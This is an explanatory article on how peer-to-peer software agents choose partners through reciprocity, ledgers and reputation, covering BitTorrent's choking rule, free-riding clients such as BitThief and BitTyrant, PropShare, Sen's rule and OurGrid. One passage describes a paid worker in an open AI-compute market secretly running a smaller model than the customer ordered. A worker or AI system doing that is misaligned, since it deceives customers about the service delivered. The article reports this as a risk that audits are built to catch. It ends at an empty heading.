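# How Software Agents Choose Partners by Past Exchanges: Reciprocity, Trust and Reputation, and How They Fail

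## Why agents need a rule for choosing partners

In a peer-to-peer network, computers with different owners share bandwidth, storage or processing time without a central server. One machine sends out pieces of a film, another stores a stranger's backup, and another runs someone else's calculation. No authority can make a machine contribute, so the software on each one has to decide which machines to serve and which to ask for help. A program that makes such decisions for itself is called a software agent, and its choice of which others to exchange with is called partner selection. A common rule is to favour partners that have helped before.

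Some computing networks rely on volunteers to lend processing time. *SwarmHarness* (2026), a proposal for distributing tasks among AI agents, describes two of them. BOINC, a platform for volunteer scientific computing, has drawn on more than 5 million computers. Petals, which spread a large language model across graphics cards in ordinary people's machines, had over 800 contributing machines at its peak. *SwarmHarness* criticizes both for not rewarding contributors, and argues that this makes BOINC more vulnerable to free riding as it grows.

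Free riding means taking resources from other agents without giving any back. It was normal on Gnutella, a file-sharing network of the 2000s. *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems* (Feldman and Chuang, 2005) cites a measurement from 2000 in which about 70% of the machines offered no files, while the top 1% offered some 37% of everything shared. A 2005 count found that 85% were free riders, though measurements from those years show conflicting trends. Wallach, Druschel and a colleague at Rice University pointed out the same weakness in shared storage, where users may have no reason to donate disk space if they can use everyone else's without contributing any.

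### The arithmetic of helping

In the donation game, the simplest model of the problem, one agent can help another at a cost c to itself, and the other gains a larger benefit b. Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, set b at 7 and c at 1 to represent file sharing, where a download is worth a lot to the recipient and the upload is a small burden on the sender.

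Suppose two agents meet once, and each can help the other. With those numbers, an agent's own payoff is as follows.

| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent helps | 6 | −1 |
| Agent refuses | 7 | 0 |

In either column, the agent is better off by exactly 1 if it refuses. Helping takes 1 from the agent and, in a single meeting, doesn't affect whether the partner helps and provides the 7. Refusing is therefore the best reply whether the partner helps or refuses. Two agents that both reason this way get 0 each, when they could have had 6 each by helping. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

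Current language models play it much as the theory predicts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four similar single-shot games, including one in which a player can give up 1 unit to give the other player 2. The models did not cooperate in any of them. People are less consistent, and roughly 30% of Gnutella's machines offered files for no reward. Feldman and Chuang describe a model that allows for this. Each user weighs their own generosity against the burden of contributing, which grows as fewer users contribute. The network survives despite its free riders unless the population's generosity falls below a certain level, at which point it collapses.

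A network can also pay for help. Ihle, Trautwein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive Mechanisms in Peer-to-Peer Networks*, found that most public networks build in some incentive, and they group these incentives into money, reputation and better service. Payment requires a system for accounts and very small transfers, and customers still have to decide whom to rely on. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, propose a market in which owners of idle graphics cards run language models for strangers. They observe that volunteers have no motive to cheat, but a paid worker can save money by secretly running a smaller model than the customer ordered.

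Without payment, help today has to bring help later. Suppose that after each meeting the same two agents meet again with probability w, so that they expect 1/(1 − w) meetings in all. Let both follow tit-for-tat: help at the first meeting, then do whatever the partner did last time. They help each other every time, and each expects a total of (b − c)/(1 − w). An agent that always refuses takes b from a tit-for-tat partner at the first meeting and gets nothing afterwards. Helping is the better policy when

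(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b.

The same condition applies to a single refusal. An agent that refuses once and then goes back to helping saves c now. With probability w the two meet again, and the partner then refuses in return, so the agent does not receive b. Refusing once benefits the agent only if c is greater than w times b.

For the file-sharing numbers, the threshold is 1/7, or about 0.14. If w is 0.5, steady help is worth 6/0.5 = 12 and steady refusal is worth 7. If w is 0.1, steady help is worth about 6.7, slightly less than refusal. The threshold is much higher in the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, where helping takes 1 from the helper and gives the recipient only 2. In that game, steady help is worth more than refusal only if the two agents have a better than even chance of meeting again.

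Mutual help can last when the condition holds, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that help will start. If all the other agents refuse to help, the first one to help loses c and gets nothing back, however high w is.

In a large network, w can be tiny. Feldman and colleagues mention file-sharing systems with more than 100,000 simultaneous users, where a machine might stay connected for only minutes. Suppose a machine in such a network makes a hundred requests before it leaves, each to a random other machine. The chance that it ever asks a particular machine it once helped is about one in a thousand, far below one in seven.

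Their simulations show the effect at a much smaller scale. Agents sent their requests at random, and each judged the others only by its own dealings with them. The average payoff settled at 3.7 per round out of a possible 6 in a run with 60 agents, but dropped to 0.5 in a run with 120.

Agents need a rule for choosing partners because tit-for-tat depends on repeated meetings. An agent that returns to those who served it before raises w, the probability that the pair will meet again. Feldman and colleagues found that agents choosing partners this way could sustain cooperation in large populations using only their own records, provided turnover was moderate.

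### Direct and indirect reciprocity

Direct reciprocity means helping those who have helped you, while indirect reciprocity means helping those known to have helped others. *On Client's Interactive Behaviour to Design Peer Selection Policies for BitTorrent-like Protocols* (Rocha and Rodrigues, 2013) describes a machine using direct reciprocity as uploading to the machines that recently sent it data fastest, and one using indirect reciprocity as uploading to those that recently passed data on to others fastest.

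Direct reciprocity fails when each agent wants something from an agent that wants nothing from it. In an example from Feldman and colleagues, A wants something from B, B wants something from C, and C wants something from A. All three gain if all three serve. But B has never received anything from A, so B turns A away if it relies only on its own record. If B can find out that A served C, it has a reason to serve A.

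Indirect reciprocity has its own threshold, in which q, the chance of knowing a stranger's record, takes the place of w. If agents help everyone except known refusers, they each earn b − c per meeting among themselves. A refuser gets b only from agents who don't know its record, so it earns b(1 − q) on average. Helping does better when q > c/b. With the file-sharing numbers, it's enough for agents to know the record of slightly more than one stranger in seven, assuming that what they know is true.

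### Leaving a partner or punishing one

In the derivation above, two agents are stuck with each other, and each can answer a refusal only with a refusal. An agent that can choose its partners has another answer, which is to go elsewhere. Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues, in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated agents that could do this. Each agent kept an expected payoff for every other agent and updated it after each dealing:

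new expectation = ω × old expectation + (1 − ω) × latest payoff,

where ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the past keeps. An agent made its offer to whichever other agent had the highest expectation, and it turned down offers from any agent below a minimum tolerance. Suppose ω is 0.7 and an agent expects 3 from a partner, the payoff for mutual cooperation in these simulations. The partner then cheats and leaves it with 0. The expectation drops to 2.1, and a second cheat takes it to about 1.5. If the tolerance is 1.6, the agent will now have nothing more to do with that partner.

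Most of these populations evolved towards nearly full cooperation. Some failed because every agent shunned every other and exchange stopped, which can't happen in fixed pairs. This could occur when agents tolerated few defections, or when they lost little by refusing partners or being isolated. Population size also matters, because a cheat runs out of partners in a small group but can keep finding new victims in a large one.

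Free choice also removes a problem in indirect reciprocity. When the system assigns partners, an agent that declines to help a known refuser gets a refusal on its own record, but if it helps, the refuser benefits despite its past refusals. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, compared random pairing with free choice in a model that scores individuals on their past giving. Random pairing produced cycles of cooperation and defection. When individuals could give to anyone in their group, or to no one, cooperation was close to its maximum.

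Punishment in the stricter sense means fining a partner that refuses to help, as well as withholding help from it. *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games on the network with punishment* (2017) simulates fines and partner switching together. Harsh fines suppressed refusers even when agents seldom changed partners. Frequent switching also suppressed them, and helpers that didn't punish then did better than punishers. The two remedies interfere with each other because refusers try to leave punishers and link to helpers, which reduces the helpers' advantage. On this evidence, leaving is the better remedy where agents can change partners often, and fines matter more where they can't.

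Retaliation still matters when agents can leave a partner. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), agents that learned from their own rewards began by defecting and came to cooperate as they got better at picking partners. They learned to cooperate only because some of them played tit-for-tat once paired, which kept the exploiters in check. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) reports a similar rise in cooperation among learning agents that select partners. Even when the agents had an action history of length one and did not know who their opponent was, mutual cooperation spread within the first 50,000 rounds and then held.

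### What an agent can know about a partner

Any of these rules needs a record, which an agent can draw from its own exchanges, other agents' reports, or a public log. Its own exchanges are the hardest to fake, but in a big network they cover few partners. They can also miss refusals. A Gnutella machine that had a requested file could ignore the request, and the machine that asked could not tell that the other had refused. Feldman and colleagues therefore based their decision rule on the services an agent has provided and consumed, so it doesn't need a list of the agent's refusals.

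Reports from other agents cover far more partners than an agent's own exchanges do, but the agent has to trust them. In the circle of A, B and C, C can falsely tell B that A served C. Reputation algorithms exist largely to decide how much weight to give these reports.

A public log lets everyone inspect the record. In Wallach and Druschel's design for shared storage, machines publish auditable records of what they use. In Lin and Zhang's market, the worker and the gateway that assigned the job both sign a receipt, which goes into a log that can be added to but not changed. Such a log can establish that both sides acknowledged the job and that nobody rewrote the entry afterwards, but not that the worker ran the right model. Checking an answer takes about as much computation as producing it, so Lin and Zhang's design picks jobs at random to audit after the work is done.

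AI agents now have public logs of this sort on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single party controls. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes ERC-8004, a standard with separate registries for agents' identities, clients' feedback and independent checks of the agents' work.

All these records are attached to a name, and in an open system names are very easy to create. In Lin and Zhang's market, an identity is a cryptographic key, and anyone can generate a new one at will. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) distinguishes the account that acts on the network (protocol identity) from the party behind it (economic identity), and ERC-8004 supplies only the account.

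Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. It removes the incentive to help that repeated meetings create. An agent that takes the benefit b and then changes its name meets the next helper as a stranger, so each meeting is like a single meeting and refusing to help is again its best reply. Sybil identities are multiple identities that one party secretly runs. They make reports and logs unreliable, because a party with enough identities can use some of them to vouch for others.

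## Favouring whoever gave most recently: tit-for-tat in BitTorrent

BitTorrent is a protocol for distributing large files, and its rule for choosing partners is a form of tit-for-tat with a very short memory. *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (Cohen, 2003) describes how people who download the same file at the same time also upload parts of it to one another, so the publisher doesn't have to send everyone a full copy. Each person runs a program called a client. A running client is a peer, and the peers exchanging one file form a swarm. A server called the tracker gives each peer a random list of others in the swarm, but each peer decides which of them to upload to.

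Direct reciprocity works better in a swarm than in a general file-sharing network. All the downloaders need the same file, and each normally fetches the pieces that the fewest of its neighbours have, so any two usually have something to trade. Cutting the file into pieces, typically a quarter of a megabyte each, turns one download into a long series of exchanges. Peers review their partners every ten seconds, so two that stay connected for ten minutes go through 60 reviews. If each review counts as a meeting in the donation game, w is about 0.98, far above the file-sharing threshold of 1/7. Peers can also check what they receive, because the publisher supplies a digital fingerprint of every piece.

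### How a peer decides whom to serve

A peer follows four steps:

1. It measures how fast each neighbour is sending it data, as an average over roughly the last 20 seconds.
2. Every ten seconds, it ranks the neighbours that need pieces from it by that rate.
3. It uploads to the neighbours at the top of the ranking and refuses the others until the next review. By default it has four upload slots.
4. It gives one slot to a neighbour regardless of rate, and passes that slot to another neighbour every 30 seconds.

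Cohen (2008, *The BitTorrent Protocol Specification*) counts the random slot as one of the four, which leaves three for the fastest senders. In BitTorrent, a refusal to upload is called a "choke" and the random slot is called an "optimistic unchoke".

The numbers reflect the behaviour of TCP, the standard internet method for sending data reliably. TCP performs badly over many simultaneous uploads, so a peer has only a few upload slots. A new transfer takes several seconds to reach full speed, so switching partners much more often than every ten seconds would waste capacity. Thirty seconds is long enough for an upload to reach full speed, and then for the neighbour to start sending data back and reach full speed as well.

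Earlier versions ranked neighbours by long-term totals of data sent and received. Cohen abandoned this method because it performed poorly. Peers join and leave, and the value of a connection changes too fast for old totals to be a good guide.

Suppose peer P can upload 60 KB/s, so each of its four slots carries 15 KB/s. It has six neighbours, all of which need pieces it holds. One of them, F, has just connected and currently has the random slot.

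| Neighbour | Sends to P (KB/s) | P's decision | Receives from P (KB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | slot by rate | 15 |
| B | 22 | slot by rate | 15 |
| C | 15 | slot by rate | 15 |
| D | 12 | refusal | 0 |
| E | 4 | refusal | 0 |
| F | 0 | random slot | 15 |

D sends 12 KB/s and gets nothing back, while F gets 15 KB/s without having sent anything. F receives 450 KB over its 30 seconds in the slot, enough for one complete piece and most of another.

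F follows the same rule, and its ranking now includes P at 15 KB/s. If F gives P a slot as a result, and F's average rate to P reaches 20 KB/s, F will rank third at P's next review. P then gives the random slot to another peer, perhaps E, and C loses its place even though it's still sending 15 KB/s. If F sends nothing, P stops sending to F once the random slot goes to another peer, but F keeps the 450 KB it has received.

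### What the random slot gains and gives away

Without the random slot, P could not discover that F was a better partner than C. Newcomers could not get started either, because a peer with no pieces has nothing to send and so can't earn a slot by its upload rate. Cohen compares the random slot to tit-for-tat's cooperative first move. The specification also gives newcomers an advantage, since a new connection is three times as likely to start in the random slot as at any other place in the rotation.

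Random slots also help a peer whose partners have all stopped serving it. If a neighbour hasn't delivered a piece for over a minute, the peer stops serving that neighbour except through a random slot. This often leaves the peer with several random slots at once, so it finds new partners sooner.

In exchange, P gives away a quarter of its upload capacity regardless of what anyone has contributed. If every peer does the same and the choices are even, each peer can expect to hold one random slot at any time. By this rough estimate, a free rider can download at about a quarter of the swarm's average upload speed without sending anything. With four times the usual number of neighbours, it could expect to hold four random slots and download at about the average speed.

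Removing the slot also has a drawback. Levin, LaCurts and colleagues, in *BitTorrent is an Auction*, describe a proposal by Jun and Ahamad in which a peer uploads to each neighbour until it has given a fixed amount more than it has received. This punished free riders more heavily, but the average download took longer.

### The case for robustness and the client that gave nothing

Cohen bases his argument that BitTorrent's incentives make it robust on trades between pairs of peers. Suppose two fast peers are both uploading to slow partners and getting little back. Once they find each other, each can drop a slow partner, and both will download faster. As peers keep making such switches, the swarm should approach a state in which no two peers could both gain by trading with each other. Cohen calls this Pareto efficiency, and he relies on the idea that such local improvements tend to produce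 a good result overall. Peers that upload more should also download more, which gives users a reason to contribute.

Cohen's evidence was that BitTorrent worked in practice. By 2003 it routinely delivered files of hundreds of megabytes to hundreds of simultaneous downloaders, and the largest swarms had over a thousand. This is good evidence that the rule copes with heavy demand and with peers that leave after a few minutes, but weaker evidence about cheating, because a swarm can run well when nearly everyone uses the standard client. Cohen didn't report a test against a client designed to exploit the rule.

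Locher, Moore and colleagues ran such a test in *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap* (2006). They built BitThief, a client that never uploads any real data, and used it to download entire files at high speed. It worked even in swarms without seeds, which are peers that have the whole file and only upload, so it could get everything it needed from peers that were supposed to be trading.

BitThief kept asking the tracker for more addresses and entered as many random slots as it could. Levin and colleagues note that this always shortens a user's expected download time, so every self-interested user has a reason to do it. If a large share of a swarm did so, downloads would slow down for everyone.

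### BitTyrant: the smallest contribution that earns a return

BitThief exploited the random slot. In *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?* (2007), Piatek, Isdal and colleagues showed that a client could also exploit the slots that go to the fastest senders. They observed peers at more than 300,000 internet addresses over 48 hours and used the peers' upload speeds to model how much a peer must send to earn a slot.

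In the model, a peer that sent about 14 KB/s to a partner was almost certain to get a slot in return, and sending more earned it little extra. A peer sending 100 KB/s to each partner could cut this to 15 KB/s and reduce its chance of a slot by only 1%. A further cut to 10 KB/s would reduce the chance by roughly 40%. Very slow peers almost never earned a slot by their upload rate, but they still downloaded faster than they uploaded because others gave them random slots. Fast peers supplied the difference, and Piatek and colleagues compare the effect to a progressive tax.

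Their modified client, BitTyrant, estimates two rates for each neighbour, the lowest upload rate that will get it a slot (u) and the download rate it will then receive (d). Every ten seconds it ranks the neighbours by d/u, highest first, and uploads to them in that order until it has used up its capacity. A neighbour that returns 30 KB/s for an upload of 10 KB/s therefore ranks above one that returns 40 KB/s for 20 KB/s.

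BitTyrant finds u by trial and error. It cuts its offer to a neighbour by 10% after the neighbour has reciprocated for three rounds, and raises it by 20% if the neighbour fails to reciprocate. An opening offer of 15 KB/s would fall to 13.5, then 12.2, then 10.9 over nine successful rounds, and would rise to 13.1 if the neighbour then stopped reciprocating. BitTyrant uses the bandwidth it saves to upload to additional partners, and it collects as many addresses as it can.

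Piatek and colleagues tested BitTyrant on 114 live swarms. They joined each swarm with BitTyrant and an unmodified copy of Azureus, then the most popular client, at the same time, and limited each to 128 KB/s of upload. BitTyrant's median gain was about 70%, roughly the difference between a 17-minute download and a ten-minute one. A quarter of the downloads finished at least twice as fast with BitTyrant. In 12 swarms the difference was under 10%, possibly because slow seeds limited every client's speed.

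When every peer used BitTyrant, the outcome depended on what fast peers did with their spare capacity. In an experiment on 350 machines in PlanetLab, a research network, all peers ran BitTyrant but still uploaded as much as they could. Downloads were faster than with the standard client because fast peers found enough partners sooner.

In a second experiment, fast peers uploaded no more than 100 KB/s, the point beyond which uploading more barely improved their own downloads. Slow peers' downloads then took 733 seconds on average, compared with 314 without the cap. Even peers with 100 KB/s of capacity took 190 seconds instead of 108. A purely self-interested user has reason to withhold capacity that brings no return, so the second experiment better shows what happens if everyone acts on their incentives.

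Piatek and colleagues concluded that tit-for-tat does discourage free riding, but that BitTorrent owed most of its performance to donations from a small minority of fast peers. They thought BitTorrent worked well because most people ran the client unmodified and didn't try to cheat. This robustness is weaker than the kind Cohen argued for, since it depends on users' habits and could disappear if a greedy client became popular.

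### An auction with equal prizes

Levin and colleagues argued in 2008 that BitTorrent had never used tit-for-tat. They modelled each peer as auctioning its bandwidth. Neighbours bid by uploading to the peer, the highest bidders win slots of equal size, and one more slot goes to a random neighbour.

Under tit-for-tat, an agent's reward depends only on how it treated its partner, but in BitTorrent it also depends on how much the agent's rivals send. A neighbour that narrowly beats its rivals receives as much as one that beats them by a wide margin. In the round above, A sends P 32 KB/s and receives 15, while D sends 12 and receives nothing unless it gets the random slot, even though it cooperates in every round. A could send only 13 and still receive 15. The best strategy is to send the lowest amount that still wins, and BitTyrant is a method of searching for that amount.

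Because slots are equal, a peer can also gain by using false identities. If A splits its 32 KB/s between two identities that send 16 KB/s each, both send more than C, and A receives 30 KB/s without uploading any more in total.

The auction model led Levin and colleagues to a new way of cheating. Only neighbours that need a peer's pieces will bid for its bandwidth, so a peer gains by staying needed for as long as possible. If it shows two neighbours different pieces, they can fetch one each and then trade with each other. A strategic peer therefore hides most of what it has. When a neighbour loses interest, the peer reveals one more piece to that neighbour, choosing the one that most of its other neighbours already have or know about. In a trial on PlanetLab, a peer that did this held its neighbours' interest for longer and finished sooner than one that reported its pieces honestly. When all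 the peers did it, downloads took 12% longer on average.

### Rewards in proportion to contributions

The remedy that Levin and colleagues propose is to replace equal slots with proportional shares. If a peer has upload capacity B, and neighbour j sent it b_j in the last round, then j receives

B × b_j / (the total that all neighbours sent).

Their client, PropShare, divides 80% of its capacity this way and uses the remaining 20% to try out new partners. With the same six neighbours, P would divide 48 KB/s among the five that contributed and could offer 12 KB/s to F.

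| Neighbour | Sends to P (KB/s) | Receives under BitTorrent's rule | Receives under PropShare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 15 | 18.1 |
| B | 22 | 15 | 12.4 |
| C | 15 | 15 | 8.5 |
| D | 12 | 0 | 6.8 |
| E | 4 | 0 | 2.3 |
| F | 0 | 15 | 12.0 |

If A now cuts its contribution to 13 KB/s, its return falls from 18.1 to about 9.5 KB/s. False identities no longer help it either, because two identities that send 16 KB/s each receive about 9.0 each, for the same total of 18.1. In general, a party that contributes C in total, while others contribute y, receives the fraction C/(C + y) however many identities it uses.

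Levin and colleagues call PropShare strategy-proof, but by their own analysis, a peer that knew everyone's capacities and bids could do better by dividing its uploads differently. In their simulations, such a peer's allocations differed from PropShare's by about 30%, but its downloads were less than 1% faster, so peers have little to gain from trying this.

A more important limit is that the analysis treats each user's upload budget as fixed and covers only how to divide it among partners. It leaves out users who upload less to save bandwidth for something else, the behaviour that more than doubled slow peers' download times in the BitTyrant experiment.

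PropShare downloaded faster than the standard client on 20 of 21 live swarms, with a limit of 100 KB/s. BitTyrant was often faster still, as expected of a client built to exploit the standard one. In further tests on about 110 PlanetLab machines, BitTyrant users gained the most when they were a small minority, and lost part of their advantage as others switched to it. PropShare users kept their short download times as their numbers grew, but the remaining users of the standard client had to wait longer.

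PropShare also performed well against BitTyrant. In a swarm where everyone else ran BitTyrant, a single peer finished in 70.5 seconds on average with PropShare and 86.9 with BitTyrant. Where everyone else ran PropShare, the choice made almost no difference (107 seconds and 109). However, an all-BitTyrant swarm was faster on average than an all-PropShare swarm. BitTyrant clients recognise one another and gradually raise their uploads to each other, but BitTyrant's designers had not shown that this arrangement was safe from cheating.

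Levin and colleagues also propose a way to admit newcomers without giving them data for free. An established peer sends the newcomer an encrypted piece and tells it to forward the piece to one of the peer's regular partners. The newcomer gets the key only after the partner confirms that the piece has arrived, so it has to upload before it can use what it has downloaded, which a client like BitThief would not do.

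### Greedy clients against a newer BitTorrent

BitTorrent's own developers changed the rule in the meantime. In the newer version of the official client, the number of slots that go by rate grows with the square root of the peer's upload capacity:

slots = √(0.6 × capacity in KB/s), rounded down.

A peer with 1,000 KB/s has 24 such slots instead of four. It also has two random slots instead of one.

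Carra, Neglia and colleagues later simulated a single BitTyrant client among 350 peers sharing a 50 MB file (*On the Robustness of BitTorrent Swarms to Greedy Peers*). Against the older version with four slots, BitTyrant downloaded faster, as Piatek and colleagues had found. Against the newer version its advantage disappeared. Fast peers now divided their upload capacity among so many neighbours that each slot was much slower, and BitTyrant could no longer get a fast download from a peer by uploading only a little in return.

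BitTyrant's gain against the older version came mainly from having more connections, and it shrank when Carra and colleagues limited the number of neighbours. Searching for the lowest sufficient offer contributed little and sometimes backfired when BitTyrant cut its offers until its neighbours stopped reciprocating. It then received nothing for three rounds and had to win them back. Early in a download, a fast BitTyrant peer also uploaded up to 25 times as many pieces as a standard peer in the same position.

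These findings are compatible with the 70% gain on live swarms. Only 2% of the peers that Piatek and colleagues observed in 2006 ran the official client, and most of the popular alternatives had a fixed number of slots. BitTyrant was exploiting the clients in common use, and the newer rule prevents much of that exploitation if everyone adopts it.

The two studies disagree more sharply about mass adoption. Carra and colleagues found that average download times rose steadily as more of the swarm switched to BitTyrant, even though BitTyrant peers did not withhold capacity. Their simulation left out the special arrangement that real BitTyrant clients use with each other, because the researchers doubted it would be effective. This may explain why an all-BitTyrant swarm was slower than a standard one in their simulation but faster in the 2007 experiment. When they ran the real software on PlanetLab,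 BitTyrant showed no gain over the newer official client.

Greedy clients also have limited time to work. As fast peers find partners of similar speed, they serve slower ones less often. Carra and colleagues calculated that the fastest peers would need up to ten hours to find enough well-matched partners, longer than many downloads last, but a slow peer's chance of getting a slot from them falls well before then.

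### What current clients do

BitTyrant, BitThief and PropShare date from the 2000s, but Cohen's basic rule is still in use. In version 2.0.11 of libtorrent, a code library for building BitTorrent clients, a downloading peer uploads to the neighbours that send it data fastest, and the documentation calls this "tit-for-tat". The default is now eight upload slots, reviewed every 15 seconds. About 20% of the slots are assigned at random, and these still rotate every 30 seconds.

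libtorrent also has an optional mode that adjusts the number of slots automatically. It sorts neighbours by how fast it is uploading to them and opens another slot only if the upload rate to the next neighbour exceeds a threshold, which rises by 2 KB/s with each slot. Its settings still list a BitTyrant-style option, but that option is deprecated.

Seeds aren't downloading, so they can't rank neighbours by download rate. Under Cohen's original rule, they favoured the neighbours to which they could upload fastest. By default, a seed running libtorrent now serves its neighbours in turn, which makes it harder for one peer to take the whole file without passing anything on. The library also rejects a second connection from the same internet address unless the user allows it. This stops a free rider with a single address from taking several slots at one peer, but the free rider can still take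 one slot at each of many peers, as BitThief did.

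## Keeping a ledger of favours between pairs

A BitTorrent peer judges its neighbours by their behaviour over roughly the last 20 seconds. That is long enough when two machines are swapping pieces of one file, but not when an agent lends a processor on Monday and needs to borrow one on Friday. Such agents can keep a ledger of everything they have given to and received from each partner. They then need a rule for how much credit to extend, and designers have tried several.

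### Sen's rule: the cost of a favour against the balance

Sen (1996), in *Reciprocity*, objected that tit-for-tat ignores how much work each favour takes. Suppose A spends five minutes collecting B's photographs from a shop, then asks B for a lift to the airport, which would take B two hours. Under tit-for-tat, B agrees because A helped last time. If A keeps asking for lifts before B needs anything, B keeps agreeing.

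Sen's alternative makes the decision partly random. An agent that receives a request helps with probability

1 / (1 + exp((cost − β × average cost − balance) / τ)),

where exp(x) is e to the power x. The cost is the extra work this favour would take. The balance is what the agent has saved through this partner's help, minus what it has spent helping this partner. A higher β makes the agent more generous, and a lower τ makes the chance of help fall more sharply as the cost rises.

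Sen tested the rule on simulated couriers that deliver packages from a central depot along one of four roads. Each delivery is between one and three units away and takes effort equal to twice the distance. A courier can ask another that is about to take the same road to carry its package. If both packages are going two units out, the carrier's effort rises by 2 and the other courier saves 4.

Sen set β to 0.5 and τ to 0.75. If all distances are equally likely, the average delivery costs 4, and a courier grants a stranger a favour costing 2 half the time. The chance is 79% if the favour costs 1 and 21% if it costs 3. After one unreturned favour costing 2, the balance is −2 and the chance of another falls to 6.5%. If the partner then returns the favour and saves the courier 4, the balance is +2 and the chance rises to 93.5%. Both couriers now have a positive balance, because each favour saved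 more than it cost. (Sen also writes that one agent's balance is the negative of the other's, but under these definitions that holds only if favours save exactly what they cost.)

In groups of 25 to 100 couriers making 500 deliveries each, always helping saved about a third of the cost of working alone. Groups that used Sen's rule saved nearly as much. Sen then added selfish couriers, which asked for help but never gave any. In groups of 100 with up to half of them selfish, the selfish couriers did better than couriers working alone but worse than those that reciprocated.

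That ranking depended on how long the couriers kept working. With 25 selfish couriers among 100, the selfish ones came out ahead when there were few deliveries and fell clearly behind when there were many. Each reciprocating courier gives a selfish one a limited amount of help and then nearly stops, so a selfish courier's total gain depends on how many partners it can exploit. Reciprocating couriers keep saving each other work for as long as they keep meeting. Sen (2002), in *Believing others*, therefore assumes that agents stay in the system for a long time or that its membership changes slowly.

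Tit-for-tat beat Sen's rule on average cost by less than 5%, because agents using it never refused a useful favour over an unpaid balance. But some of those agents did far more work than others. Sen's rule, which keeps a ledger, spread the work much more evenly when everyone reciprocated.

One weakness is that the ledger does not record refusals, so a courier that turned B down yesterday still has a balance of zero with B today. A selfish courier can also keep asking until the random draw grants it a favour. With the numbers above, it would need on average two requests for its first favour from a given partner, 15 for its second and about 208 for its third. Sen suggested lowering an agent's balance each time it refuses.

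### The Network of Favors and its zero floor

Laboratories use OurGrid to lend one another idle processors. Andrade, Brasileiro and colleagues describe its ledger, the Network of Favors, in *Discouraging Free Riding in a Peer-to-Peer CPU-Sharing Grid*. When several peers want the same idle processor, its owner lends it to the one with the highest score. If the only peer asking has a poor score, the owner still lends the processor rather than leaving it idle.

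The simplest score A can give B is the work B has done for A minus the work A has done for B. A stranger scores zero and a debtor scores less, so a free rider can improve its position by whitewashing, which means returning under a new name. It will then rank above honest partners that happen to have taken more from A than they gave.

Andrade and colleagues remove this advantage by not letting the score fall below zero:

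score = max(0, received − given).

A peer that never contributes now scores zero under its old name and zero under any new one. However, an honest partner in debt also scores zero, and A can't tell the two apart. A further version adds a bonus for past contributions:

score = max(0, received − given + √received).

Suppose agent A receives requests from B, C and D at the same time. B is an old partner, C has accepted favours but never done any, and D is C under a new name.

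| Requester | Hours given to A | Hours taken from A | Plain balance | With zero floor | With floor and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 16 | 18 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain balance puts D first, the floor produces a three-way tie, and the bonus puts B first. Because the bonus uses a square root, 16 hours of past help adds 4 to the score and 1,600 hours adds only 40, which keeps the bonus from shutting out newcomers. Using a logarithm instead gave very similar results.

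The researchers simulated 100 peers, of which 25, 50 or 75 were free riders. In the main runs, each peer needed computing power in half of the turns. A contributor that didn't need its own power gave all of it to one of the peers that asked. With the plain balance and fixed names, the free riders' share of donated resources became very small. When the free riders took a new name every turn, their share rose to roughly their proportion of the population, so the ledger was little better than choosing at random. With the zero floor, their share stayed below a third of that proportion after turn 100, and the bonus lowered it further.

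To see whether that is low enough, let f be the proportion of peers that free ride, ε the share of donations they receive, and v the cost of a donation as a fraction of its benefit. For each unit of benefit donated, contributors as a group gain 1 − ε − v and free riders gain ε. Per head, contributing is better when

(1 − ε − v)/(1 − f) > ε/f, which simplifies to ε < (1 − v)f.

If ε is below f/3, contributing is better whenever v is below 2/3. In the file-sharing version of the donation game, v is 1/7. Andrade and colleagues expect v to be close to zero in OurGrid, because owners can interrupt a guest's task as soon as they need the machine.

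The ledger was also fair to contributors that gave different amounts. Their donations ranged from 1 to 19 units, and after 3,000 turns each had received about as much as it had given.

These results assume that every peer can always use more computing power, which is reasonable for laboratories with thousands of independent tasks to run. They also assume that peers stay long enough to build a record, and Andrade and colleagues warn that the scheme might work poorly with turnover as high as BitTorrent's. Within those limits, private records may be nearly enough, since Andrade, Mowbray and Cirne (2004), in *When can an autonomous reputation scheme discourage free-riding...?*, found in simulations that a very simple scheme of this kind discouraged free riding nearly as well as an ideal reputation system.

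OurGrid also went into real use. The Register (2007) reported that a government-backed project in Brazil was running reservoir simulations and weather forecasts on it, though most of the participating peers were still local. This is evidence that the software was practical, but not of how well the ledger worked against determined cheats.

### Credits in eMule's upload queue

eMule is a program for eDonkey, a file-sharing network of the 2000s in which users queue for uploads. Each copy of eMule keeps a ledger of the data it has exchanged with every other user, across all files, and moves users who have uploaded to it through its queue faster. ScarAngel's *CreditSystems*, which documents a modified version of eMule, gives the official formula. If B has uploaded U megabytes to A and downloaded D from A, then A multiplies B's waiting time by the smaller of

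2U/D and √(U + 2).

The multiplier stays between 1 and 10, and it is 1 if B has uploaded less than about a megabyte. A partner that has given as much as it took usually gets a multiplier of 2. The square root stops a small upload from earning a large bonus, so B has to upload 98 MB before its multiplier can reach 10. For the same file, a user with a multiplier of 10 who has waited six minutes ranks equally with a stranger who has waited an hour.

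The lower limit of 1 works like OurGrid's zero floor, since someone who never uploads has a multiplier of 1 under any name. ScarAngel's document also lists an alternative formula, Lovelace, which lacks this protection. Newcomers start at about 1, but debtors can fall to 0.1. A user who takes 30 MB without giving anything falls that far, and would wait ten times as long under the old name as under a new one.

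### Bitswap's debt ratio

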